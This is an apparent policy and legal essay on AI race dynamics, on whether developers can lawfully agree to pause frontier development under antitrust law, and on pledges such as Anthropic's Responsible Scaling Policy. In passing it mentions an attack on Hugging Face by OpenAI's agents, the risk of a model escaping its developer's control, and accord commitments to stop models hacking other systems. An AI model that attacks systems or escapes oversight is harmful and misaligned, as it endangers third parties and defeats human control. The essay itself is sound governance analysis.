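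Surprisingly, the paper finds that danger rises as teams learn more about each other's skill and their own. A team that can see a close rival knows exactly how much safety it has to give up, so it has more reason to cut that far than a team that knows nothing. More teams and more hostility between them can also raise the danger. An enforceable minimum safety level of 1 would remove the danger. The leader's expected prize would rise from 0.2 to 1, so the leader could afford to pay its rival to agree to the minimum.

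Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, ask whether binding agreements work better than rules for everyone. In their model, two developers race to finish a fixed number of steps. Taking precautions costs money and slows a developer down, while skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out the risk-taker's winnings. If skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, there are three cases:

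| Probability of disaster | Better for the developers together | What they tend to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip them |
| 33% to 78% | Take precautions | Skip them |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take them |

The developers need restraining only in the middle case. Punishing everyone who skips precautions helps there, but when the risk is below 33%, it discourages fast work that would have benefited the developers. A regulator who doesn't know the risk cannot tell these two cases apart.

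Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to commit to precautions. A commitment holds only if both sides make it. A developer that commits and then cheats is punished with a loss of speed. One that refuses to commit goes unpunished, but cautious developers respond by skipping precautions too, much as A and B race if C won't sign. In simulated populations of 100 developers that tend to copy whoever is doing well, such commitments reduced risky behaviour in the middle case without suppressing useful fast work. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), which summarises this line of work, reports the same contrast between voluntary commitments and sanctions for all.

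This is encouraging for contracts, but it assumes enforcement that a real pausing agreement would struggle to get. In the model, punishment by the other party or by an outside body such as the European Union can cut a cheat's speed from 1.5 to as little as 0.5. Few companies could lawfully cut a rival's speed by two-thirds, though a court could do it by injunction if the victim had the evidence in time. The comparison with regulation also makes voluntary agreements look better than it should, because in the model a disaster wipes out the risk-taker's winnings but harms nobody outside the race. If bystanders suffer, skipping precautions may be a bad idea even at a risk well below 33%.

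### Restraint without a court

A newer model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), drops the assumption of enforcement. Two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a constant speed g, which is below that maximum. While the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, a disaster may strike and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's.

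The outcome depends on the hazard, roughly the rate at which disasters arrive when the firms race:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and keeping permanently to the pace of safety research is not.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, keeping to that pace is an equilibrium, and unconditional racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the dividing lines are 0.5 and 1. The lower line is the extra profit growth firms get from racing together, and the upper line is the growth a firm gives up by slowing down alone.

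A contract would be most useful between the two lines, where both firms prefer restraint but neither can get it alone. In one example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival never stops racing. The leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The leader needs confidence that the rival will slow down after catching up. A signed agreement could provide that confidence even if nobody expected a court to enforce it, because each firm would want to keep to it as long as the other did.

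Below the lower line, perfect courts would achieve nothing, because both firms earn more by racing, even after accounting for disasters, and so would not sign an agreement to pause. The firms consider only how a disaster would affect their own profits, so the dividing lines would stay where they are even if a disaster cost the public a hundred times as much. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms took wider losses into account.

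Slow detection weakens restraint here, as it did in the repeated game. Suppose each firm learns of its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, a fixed time after developing it. When the hazard never rises above the upper line, restraint survives only if this delay is short enough. For a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3 in the same units, the formula gives a maximum delay of about 1.8 times the time a racing firm would take to double its profit if its rival stood still. Inspections shorten the delay, so they, rather than damages, might be the most valuable part of a pausing agreement.

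Armstrong and his co-authors found that a race becomes more dangerous when teams have more information, whereas in the newer model secrecy makes it more dangerous. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice, while firms in the newer model can respond to each other and can also use information to catch cheating. Real developers do respond to each other, so the newer model is probably the better guide to inspection. But the older result is a reason to let inspectors report whether a developer has kept to a limit without revealing how close it is to winning.

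Other recent papers disagree about whether holding back makes a developer any safer. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a catastrophe hurts everyone, so the loss cancels out when a player compares moving first with waiting. The choice then depends on the fear of coming second. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, a leader that slows down does reduce the danger. Models of rival states also disagree. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats their race as a prisoner's dilemma in which whoever pauses alone falls behind, while *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

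An agreement's design can affect the temptation to cheat. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing possible agreements between states by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning. Companies could compare their own agreements the same way. For example, if a pause left everyone's chips idle but ready to run, a company that cheated could start faster than if the chips were committed to other work under long contracts.

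*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) goes further than most in treating an agreement as a series of decisions: whether to propose it, join it, comply with it and eventually restart work. But its simulated estimates of risk during a pause assume that the parties cooperate, and it does not model repeated renewals, renegotiation, or how governments and their own laboratories would respond to each other.

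### Anthropic's conditional statement

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Scientific American dates to 4 June 2026, discusses the possibility that AI systems will soon design their own successors. It argues that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if systems existed to verify that other developers had stopped, and if others at or near the frontier verifiably slowed or paused too.

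Some accounts overstated this. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, which was preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion, was urging an industry-wide pause. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) described a market leader as saying it was prepared to halt its most lucrative products if its competitors did the same. But "we expect that we would" is a forecast of Anthropic's own behaviour, and no rival could sue if it turned out wrong.

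The statement expresses a conditional intention, whereas a conditional contract would require Anthropic to pause once certain named developers had signed the same document, and would let each of them sue if it didn't. Anthropic itself says that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but its statement doesn't specify any of these. It also wants several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to stop on the same terms, which could mean relying on the courts of rival states to enforce them.

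Even if Anthropic's statement were legally binding, it might not start a pause. Suppose two competitors published the same statement and a court would hold all three companies to it. Each would have to pause if the others did. They would keep their promises if they all paused, but also if they all kept racing while waiting for someone else to stop. Two players who each commit to copying the other have the same problem. A shared contract would solve it by setting a date for all three to pause.

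A company in the lead faces a further difficulty. In Fudenberg and Koh's equilibrium of restraint, the leader slows down while its rival is still racing to catch up, and both hold back only once they are level. Under Anthropic's condition, it would wait until others near the frontier had also stopped, because it fears that a slowdown could let the least cautious developers catch up and leave everyone less safe. If its competitor will not stop while behind, the two may never pause, even if both are sincere.

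In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, called on all laboratories to suspend their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no laboratory paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing frontier AI development, and the heads of several rival companies soon voiced support. Such support may help each company believe that the others want restraint, but it still leaves them all free to put off slowing down.

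Anthropic could go further by signing a pausing agreement that takes effect only once every rival on a list has signed and an inspector has confirmed that it can monitor them all. Until then Anthropic would carry on as before, so signing would cost it little beyond legal fees. But it could no longer back out at the last moment if it decided the pause was a mistake, for instance because a company missing from the list had caught up. A developer that meant to keep its options open would find that hard to accept, so rivals would learn more about Anthropic's intentions from a signature than from a blog post.

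Anthropic's signature would have to be irrevocable. In common-law countries, a party that makes an offer can normally withdraw it until the other side accepts, even after promising to keep it open. Each rival could prevent this by paying Anthropic a small sum for an option, a separate contract that keeps the offer open until a fixed date.

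## Competition law and agreements to slow development

Even if every major developer signed an agreement to pause, a court might refuse to enforce it because the parties are competitors. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids rivals from agreeing to charge more or produce less. Developers that pause together are agreeing to produce less for a time. If their agreement is illegal, q is zero, and they may also be penalized for making it.

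### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover almost any contract. A farmer who promises his wheat to one buyer, for example, can no longer sell it to another. Courts therefore interpret the section as forbidding only unreasonable restraints.

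Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They would judge an agreement between two bakeries to share a delivery van this way. But courts treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal per se, which means they consider no justification. If the bakeries agreed to bake a thousand fewer loaves a day, they could not defend the agreement by proving that eating less bread would be healthier for their customers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) lists limits on output, along with price fixing and dividing up markets, among the agreements that courts usually treat as illegal per se.

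Courts sometimes make an exception for an unfamiliar arrangement or for an industry that cannot exist without some cooperation. In *NCAA v Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football because teams cannot play each other without agreeing on rules, but it still ruled against the college association.

The Justice Department can bring civil or criminal cases under section 1. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can bring civil ones. Private plaintiffs who win recover three times their loss, plus legal fees. Suppose a pause between developers A and B costs their customers 2 in total. Damages would then be 6. If A and B split them equally, each pays 3, which is more than the 2 it gained by pausing instead of racing. If B has run out of money, A may have to pay all 6. With an even chance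 of losing the case and an equal split, each expects to pay 1.5, which cuts its expected gain from the pause to 0.5 before it pays its own lawyers.

An illegal agreement is also of little use against a developer that breaks it, because courts will not order anyone to carry out an illegal restraint. They can enforce a part of the deal that makes sense by itself. In *Kelly v Kosuga* (1959), the Supreme Court made a buyer pay for onions he had bought under a deal that also kept onions off the market, because the sale made sense without that restraint. In a pausing agreement, however, the restraint is the whole purpose, so a developer that wanted to break the pause could defend itself by arguing that the agreement was illegal.

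### Safety as a defence

The US Supreme Court has rejected the argument that competition can be too dangerous. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), an association had forbidden its members to discuss prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that bidding on price would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. As Felstead recounts, the Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not argue that their profession was better off without it.

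Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with developers because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. The point about outsiders is fairly weak, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the danger is a better reason to treat AI differently, although the 1978 ruling made no exception for very large dangers.

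A more promising defence is that a pause helps competition. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. Suppose the AI industry's future output is worth 100, but a disaster has a 10% chance of wiping it out, so its expected output is 90. If a pause reduces output by 2 and halves the risk, expected output rises to about 93 (95% of 98). This turns the case for safety into a claim about output, which courts can consider under the rule of reason, but the developers would have to persuade a judge to accept highly disputed probabilities.

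Lawrence also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, under which competitors may restrict each other as far as a legitimate joint project reasonably requires. For example, two developers that ran a joint testing laboratory might agree not to release a model until the laboratory had finished testing it. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the developers have limited their options by talking about slowing down. He says they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated any delay as a consequence. A judge would still ask whether the testing required the delay, and a pause that lasted six months regardless of the test results would be hard to defend this way.

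### Two cases about cleaner cars

Competition authorities have twice accused car makers of agreeing to hold back a technology. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American car makers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay equipment that reduced air pollution. The department said they shared their patents and agreed that none would install a new device before the others. It also said they agreed to tell California that devices to clean exhaust fumes could not be ready before the 1967 models. After the state approved other companies' devices, the car makers fitted their own to the 1966 models.

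The car makers settled before trial that autumn by accepting a consent decree, a court order agreed between the parties, without admitting wrongdoing. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls, restricted the technical information they could exchange, and required them to license certain patents free of charge. Farmers who blamed smog for harming their crops later sued for damages, but a federal appeals court held in 1973 that they lacked standing because they were outside the part of the economy where competition had allegedly broken down.

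A similar European Commission case against Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group ended in 2021. Their engineers had met for years to discuss a system that sprays a liquid called AdBlue into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A bigger AdBlue tank lets a car clean its exhaust more thoroughly between refills. The companies agreed on tank sizes and assured each other that none would try to clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, or about $1 billion. Daimler paid no fine because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limiting technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets.

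The Commission objected to rival car makers agreeing on how good their products would be, and an agreement to pause development does that too. That holds even though developers could fairly say that they were holding back technology that may endanger the public, whereas the car makers held back technology that would have protected it. An agreement to limit safety measures would resemble the car makers' agreement more closely. According to Clubic, Roger Alford, a former deputy head of the antitrust division, warns that developers could face a case over product quality if they agreed *not* to adopt certain safeguards.

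The Commission told the companies that they could cooperate on some of what the engineers had discussed, such as standardising the opening through which drivers fill the AdBlue tank and setting common quality standards for the liquid. The illegal agreement grew out of technical meetings that were partly legitimate, which is a reason for developers to have lawyers present when their safety teams meet.

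### Four versions of coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for a pause among AI developers is *Coordinated pausing* (2023) by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under their plan, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and tells the others, who stop work on similar models. None of them publishes related research. Work resumes once the developers understand the capability and have adequate safeguards. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each.

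| Version | How it works | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | Developers contract with each other to hire a tester, report failures and pause | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer contracts separately with the same auditor and pauses when told that any developer's model has failed | Considerable, but easier to defend |
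| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for obeying it |

A developer that pauses on its own is fairly safe because section 1 requires an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that customers could not sue telephone companies merely because the companies had all behaved alike. If developer A stops work after reading about a dangerous test result and developer B stops a week later for the same reason, neither has broken the law.

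The difference between acting alone and making an agreement can be small, however. Felstead thinks OpenAI might be acting alone if it merely stopped competing with a safer project, as it promises in its Charter. But OpenAI also promises there to assist that project on terms settled case by case. The other developer would presumably have to accept those terms, and once it did, the two would have an agreement.

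An offer that nobody accepts can also cause legal trouble, because the FTC has its own power to act against unfair methods of competition. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts. Valassis's chief executive had described, on a public call with investors, the terms on which the company would stop a price war with its only rival. A developer that announces it will slow down if its competitors do is making a broadly similar statement, though with a much better motive.

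Even if developers sign separate contracts with the same auditor, a court may still find an agreement between them. In *Interstate Circuit v United States* (1939), a cinema chain in Texas sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight and demanded restrictions on rival cinemas. The Supreme Court inferred that the distributors had conspired, without proof that they had spoken to each other. Developers that each signed with one auditor, knowing that the others had signed the same terms, would be in a similar position. Felstead points out that a test failure at one company would still reduce another company's output.

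The auditor's independence could still help. If the auditor set its own tests, applied them to every developer and could not make exceptions, the developers would have less influence over each other's output. Felstead suggests that this could support an argument for the rule of reason, and that the auditor might qualify as a standard-setting body. But rivals can misuse safety standards. In *Allied Tube v Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring had paid for 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit. The Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied to what the makers had done.

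### How a working pause proves the agreement

The measures Felstead lists for making a pausing agreement credible (commitment, notification, verification and consequences for defection) also make it easier to prove in an antitrust case. A signed contract proves that the developers agreed. Notices of failed tests show that they reported to each other, and an inspector's monthly certificates show that they kept their output below a limit. A deposit of $10 billion shows how seriously they took the agreement.

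A judge may find the arrangement familiar, because ordinary cartels have the same problem as A and B. Each member gains by secretly selling more than it promised, so the members need a way to check each other's sales. In the 1990s the leading makers of citric acid reported their sales to each other, and a company that sold more than its share had to buy from those that had sold less. An economist could describe both that system and a pausing agreement with the same payoff table.

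Private tribunals can increase the legal risk. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that sold copies of their work, and they enforced the agreement with inspections, tribunals and fines. The Supreme Court held that the FTC could forbid the whole system, and counted the tribunals against the Guild because they took over the work of government. Developers who used the diamond dealers' methods would run the same risk, especially if they persuaded chip makers not to supply a newcomer.

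Developers could reduce the legal risk by removing the deposits, inspections and penalties, but doing so would also lower q and D. They would be left with voluntary pausing, which is lawful because each developer remains free to race.

### Amodei's proposal

This became a practical problem on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposes three steps: evaluators inside each company, coordination among developers on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Amodei argued that AI was speeding up its own development faster than safety research could follow, and he cited the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, stresses that he wanted to slow development, not halt it.

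Amodei knew that coordination might be illegal. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that it would help if the US government mediated discussions between companies or at least enabled them. The government would not have to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose AI company is now called SpaceXAI, expressed support the same day. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not think developers needed to "wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google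 DeepMind for several weeks.

President Trump dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that the companies kept asking, and by early October had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would permit much more than certain conversations.

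### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies breached section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this makes subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini less valuable. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide and want treble damages and an injunction.

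Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on the executives' public statements and press reports. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Tom's Hardware, citing the Associated Press, reports that the plaintiffs say the coordination began in July, when leading developers signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

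According to Stan, they also use Amodei's caution against him, arguing that asking for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that going ahead without one shows intent. If courts accepted this argument, a company would have a reason not to ask publicly whether a safety plan was legal.

The plaintiffs accept that AI development should slow down for safety, but say that each company should be responsible for its own products. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is similar to the Supreme Court's answer to the engineers.

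The agreement may be the hardest thing to prove. An executive who calls a rival's essay right has not clearly promised to do anything, and the companies could say that each was free to go on as before. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the alleged agreement, and not a company's own safety problems, delayed a product. OpenAI, for example, had paused some training after the Hugging Face attack, before Amodei's essay appeared. Damages would also be hard to estimate, because nobody knows how much better a subscriber's chatbot would have been without the alleged slowdown. But if Lehane's weeks of joint work included talks about release dates, the companies' internal records might provide the evidence that the plaintiffs now lack.

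SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and send the dispute with its own customers to arbitration. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026). The judge has since refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other defendants, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on 16 November. The ruling does not by itself settle whether any of the claims belong in arbitration or whether the companies broke the law.

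If the plaintiffs eventually win an injunction, the court will forbid the companies to coordinate a slowdown, even though an injunction is also the remedy that could best enforce an agreement to pause.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Many people who argue about an antitrust exemption have different kinds of cooperation in mind. A developer that warns its rivals about a way to get past their models' safeguards gives them information, and each rival decides what to do with it. Developers that agree not to release a model before March are no longer each deciding for themselves when to release. Antitrust law has long been fairly permissive about sharing information of the first kind and strict about agreements of the second. Sharing release plans is harder to classify, because a developer that tells a rival when it will launch may be warning it of a danger or inviting it to wait.

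In 2014, the US agencies said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that their statement covered technical information such as threat signatures and defensive measures. It did not cover prices, output or business plans, so it does not settle whether developers may coordinate the pace of AI development or the timing of releases.

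Some of the officials who oppose an exemption are open to cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the antitrust division under President Biden, says that legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don’t prohibit that kind of work". Stanley Woodward, who now heads the division, also thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and has offered to meet any developer with a concern. As Mondaq reports them, neither remark amounts to permission for developers to agree on the pace of development.

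Kanter also thinks companies can deliver safe products without coordinating, and Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, says the government can already act against dangerous or defective ones under existing laws. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta says customers will not buy dangerous products, so developers have good reason to fix them. His argument is convincing for dangers that customers notice, but less so when a model serves its users well and puts everyone else at risk. In that case, a developer that slows down to protect strangers loses customers to a rival that does not.

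Andrew Ferguson, the current FTC chair, worries more about the companies' motives. When companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, he said in September, "everyone should be deeply suspicious". He argued that regulation keeps newcomers out, while an exemption lets the established companies stop competing with each other. He was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to a few companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the request a pretext for a cartel.

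The developers' game gives some support to this suspicion. A and B each get 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, whether or not the technology endangers anyone else, so their wish to pause is poor evidence that a pause is in the public interest. A pause also keeps the leading developer ahead. AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* adds that a company helping to set a safety threshold gains influence over when competitors can release their models.

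Felstead shares some of these concerns and opposes a general exemption. He still wants a narrow mechanism, with conditions that prevent ordinary collusion, because legal uncertainty can deter even lawful cooperation. A company's lawyers have to consider the risk of years of litigation by people the federal agencies do not control. In an earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), he suggests that fear of such litigation may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's publicly released models in their joint exercise in 2025.

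The critics of an exemption have the better case on exchanging safety information. But relying on existing law for a binding pause is seriously risky, because of the 1978 ruling and the rule against output limits. The question was still open on 17 November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a coordinated slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

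### Ways to make a pause lawful

An agency cannot issue the kind of waiver Amodei requested on its own. It can decide not to sue, but it cannot stop others from suing under the Sherman Act. In *United States v Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices pointed out that federal officials had known about their buying programme. The Supreme Court held that the officials' knowledge or tacit approval did not give the companies immunity, which only Congress could grant.

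Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers already have more room to cooperate than the antitrust debate suggests. The main existing and proposed routes to cooperation protect developers against different parties.

| Route | What developers get | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department's present intentions about one plan | Suits by the FTC, states and private plaintiffs |
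| New agency guidelines | Advance notice of how the federal agencies will judge cooperation | Suits by states and private plaintiffs |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | The rule of reason, and single instead of treble damages | Agreements to limit output, which it excludes |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A defence to federal and state antitrust claims | Whether the government will approve one |
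| Statutory duty to pause | No need for an agreement between rivals | Whether Congress will pass it |

To get a business review letter, developers would describe their plan to the Justice Department, which would say whether it currently intended to challenge the plan. The department may decline to take a position, and it can change its mind later. Even a favourable letter would not stop subscribers from suing, or stop a developer accused of breaking the pause from arguing that the contract was illegal. The procedure is therefore best suited to a modest plan such as joint testing, which does not depend on a court enforcing a limit on output.

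Guidelines have the same weakness but could help many companies at once. The agencies' 2000 guidelines included "safety zones" for cooperation that was very unlikely to harm competition. One covered competitors whose combined market share was no more than 20%. Another covered joint research if at least three independent research efforts could take its place. A pause would fit neither, because it works only if nearly all the leading developers join. A 25% threshold, which one research group proposed to the agencies this year, would help little.

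The agencies withdrew those guidelines in December 2024, over Ferguson's dissent, and began consulting on new ones in February 2026. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Mondaq's article, written after Amodei's essay, mentions only that the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance. The agencies could at least use new guidelines to explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason.

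The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 does bind courts. It requires them to judge joint research and standard-setting under the rule of reason, and it limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss if the participants have notified the agencies. In the earlier example, damages for the customers' loss would fall from 6 to 2. Joint safety tests would probably qualify. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, and generally those that restrict the participants' other research, so it would not cover a pause on releases or training. Felstead proposes amending it to allow pauses linked to specific dangers, under a process that is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

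Congress has a simpler model for protecting only information sharing: the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which exempted exchanges of cyber threat information from the antitrust laws altogether. Felstead reports that the Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for exchanging information or assistance about the risks of frontier models. The draft would also let the agencies ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption would otherwise protect.

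The Defense Production Act of 1950, a Korean War law for directing industry in emergencies, comes much closer to the waiver Amodei wanted. Under section 708, the president can authorise voluntary agreements between companies to meet a threat to national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose, and officials supervise the meetings. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power so that companies could coordinate supplies of masks and medicines.

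That agreement was meant to increase supplies, and using the same power to slow an industry would be new. The president, who has called the danger a hoax, would also have to find that a threat exists, which seems unlikely. Approval would not make a pause binding. Companies in the 2020 agreement could leave by giving written notice, so developers that wanted a binding pause would need a separate promise to stay. No American exemption, including this defence, would protect developers from the European Commission, which can fine companies for agreements that affect competition in Europe.

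Felstead considers a law requiring developers to pause the cleanest solution, but also the least likely in the near term. A developer that stops because the law requires it has not conspired with anyone. Developers may also lobby for such a law together, because the Supreme Court has held since *Noerr* (1961) that the Sherman Act does not forbid competitors from jointly seeking legislation, even if it would hurt their rivals. A and B could therefore ask Congress to require a pause, even though agreeing between themselves to pause might break the law.

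Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let a federal judge halt a dangerous model, though the order would not pause the developer's competitors. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Department of Commerce could request the order if there was a foreseeable risk that the model would soon cause over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or losses above $1 billion. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. In late November 2026, Tam reported in *United States*, a summary of American AI safety rules, that Congress had not yet passed any of the proposals for suspending or shutting down dangerous systems.

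## How governments turn pledges into legal duties

A government can bind developers that have signed nothing, including companies founded after everyone else has agreed. It could order a pause directly, but legislators have mostly attached penalties to promises that developers already make in public. This is a form of public enforcement, meaning that a government body enforces the promise under a statute or an order, and no private party needs the right to sue. Two pledges by AI developers, one in 2023 and one in 2026, had no public enforcer.

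### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards Anthropic would need at each. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic originally wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Before 2026 Anthropic also described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable.

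Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that language. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors, such as keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, from what it recommends for the whole industry. *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Cravath, reports that Anthropic would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous work if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now also publishes safety goals, which it describes as public goals "rather than being hard commitments". In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but rivals can't rely on that because every company has the same freedom.

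Anthropic (2026) said it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards planned for later models.

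Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the main justification is a collective action problem. If Anthropic stopped and its competitors did not, it would fall behind and less careful companies might take the lead. This is the payoff of 0 for holding back alone in the developers' game. Anthropic also had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

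Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny and possibly regulation. Admitting to high risk in a report will not provoke the same reaction. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely judges its own progress. But Williams and Freund came to view the new policy more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep.

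The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. A later version extended this exception to cases where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that readers could easily think Anthropic was "binding [itself] to the mast", although it had always been able to revise the policy.

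Anthropic had revised the policy three more times by the end of May, according to its own log (Anthropic, 2026). Not every revision loosened it. The second of the three gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers, but the trustees did not gain a veto over future revisions.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House also calls its Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its four measures. Each company agreed to:

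- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
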